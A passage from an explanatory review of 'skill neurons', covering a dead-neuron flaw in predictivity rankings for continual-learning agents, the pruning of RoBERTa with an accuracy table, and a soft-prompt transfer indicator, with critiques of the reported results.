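GraMa measures the capacity to learn, while the predictivity score is meant to find neurons that carry a skill. The objection to activations doesn't apply directly to the predictivity score, because it compares a neuron's activation with that neuron's own mean, so the size of the activations doesn't matter. A neuron whose activation moves between 0.001 and 0.002 can score as highly as one that moves between 1 and 2.

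However, skewed neurons score highly when an agent usually succeeds, and dead neurons are an extreme case. A neuron that always outputs 0 is never above its mean, so it scores 0.9 if the agent succeeds on 90 per cent of steps. The ranking could then place dead neurons above many working ones.

Protecting a dead neuron has no effect, since its incoming weights don't change anyway. If the top fifth contained many dead neurons, NBSP would protect fewer working neurons than random selection does, which would leave the agent freer to learn. That might explain why agents learned new tasks somewhat better with skill neurons than with random ones, but it can't explain why they also forgot less. With replay alone, the forgetting measure was 0.41 to 0.50 on the three cycles, and masking only dead neurons would not change it. With skill neurons masked, it fell to between 0.07 and 0.18. Researchers could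 rule out the problem by removing neurons with constant activations before ranking the rest.

### Pruning and transfer in language models

Skill neurons were first used in language models. In 2022, Wang and colleagues used them to shrink RoBERTa. In each of the top nine of its 12 layers, they kept the 2 per cent of feed-forward neurons that were most predictive for a task (about 61 of 3,072) and fixed the others at their baseline activations.

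A neuron with a fixed activation always adds the same vector to the layer's output, so its contribution can move into the bias:

$$b_2' = b_2 + \sum_{i\ \text{fixed}} a_{\mathrm{bsl},i}\,V_i$$

Here $a_{\mathrm{bsl},i}$ is the baseline activation of neuron $i$ and $V_i$ is its row of outgoing weights. After this step, the neuron's weights are no longer needed. The pruned model had 66.6 per cent of the original parameters and ran 1.32 to 1.38 times as fast on an ordinary processor. The table gives its accuracy after prompt tuning.

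| Data set | Full model (%) | Pruned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 89.3 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 87.6 |
| Tweets | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 70.0 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Pruning hardly changed accuracy on the topic and tweet tasks, but lowered it by 6.8 points on MNLI and 4.7 on QNLI, the two tasks that require comparing sentences. Wang and colleagues describe the pruned model as generally comparable to the full one, which is accurate for the topic tasks but somewhat overstates its performance on MNLI.

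They don't report what happens when the remaining 2 per cent are random neurons. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the accuracy depends on having kept the skill neurons, because they tuned the prompts on the pruned model, which gave it a chance to adapt, and left the attention modules and the bottom three layers intact. Each task also needs its own pruned model, which reduces the saving for anyone who wants one model for many tasks.

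Lan and colleagues suggest pruning agents in a similar way but leave it to future work. This would be riskier for agents, because pruning by predictivity would remove neurons like the contact neuron in the earlier example, even if the agent needs them.

The other use was to predict whether a soft prompt trained for one task would work on another without further training. An earlier indicator measured the overlap between the neurons that two prompts activate, including many neurons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues counted only the top 20 per cent of skill neurons for the new task. This raised the average rank correlation between the indicator and how well the prompts transferred from 0.53 to 0.71.

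That is a useful improvement for such a simple change, and it fits the finding that similar tasks have similar skill neurons. But with only seven tasks, each new task has at most six prompts from other tasks to rank, so a few changes in rank can shift the correlation a lot.
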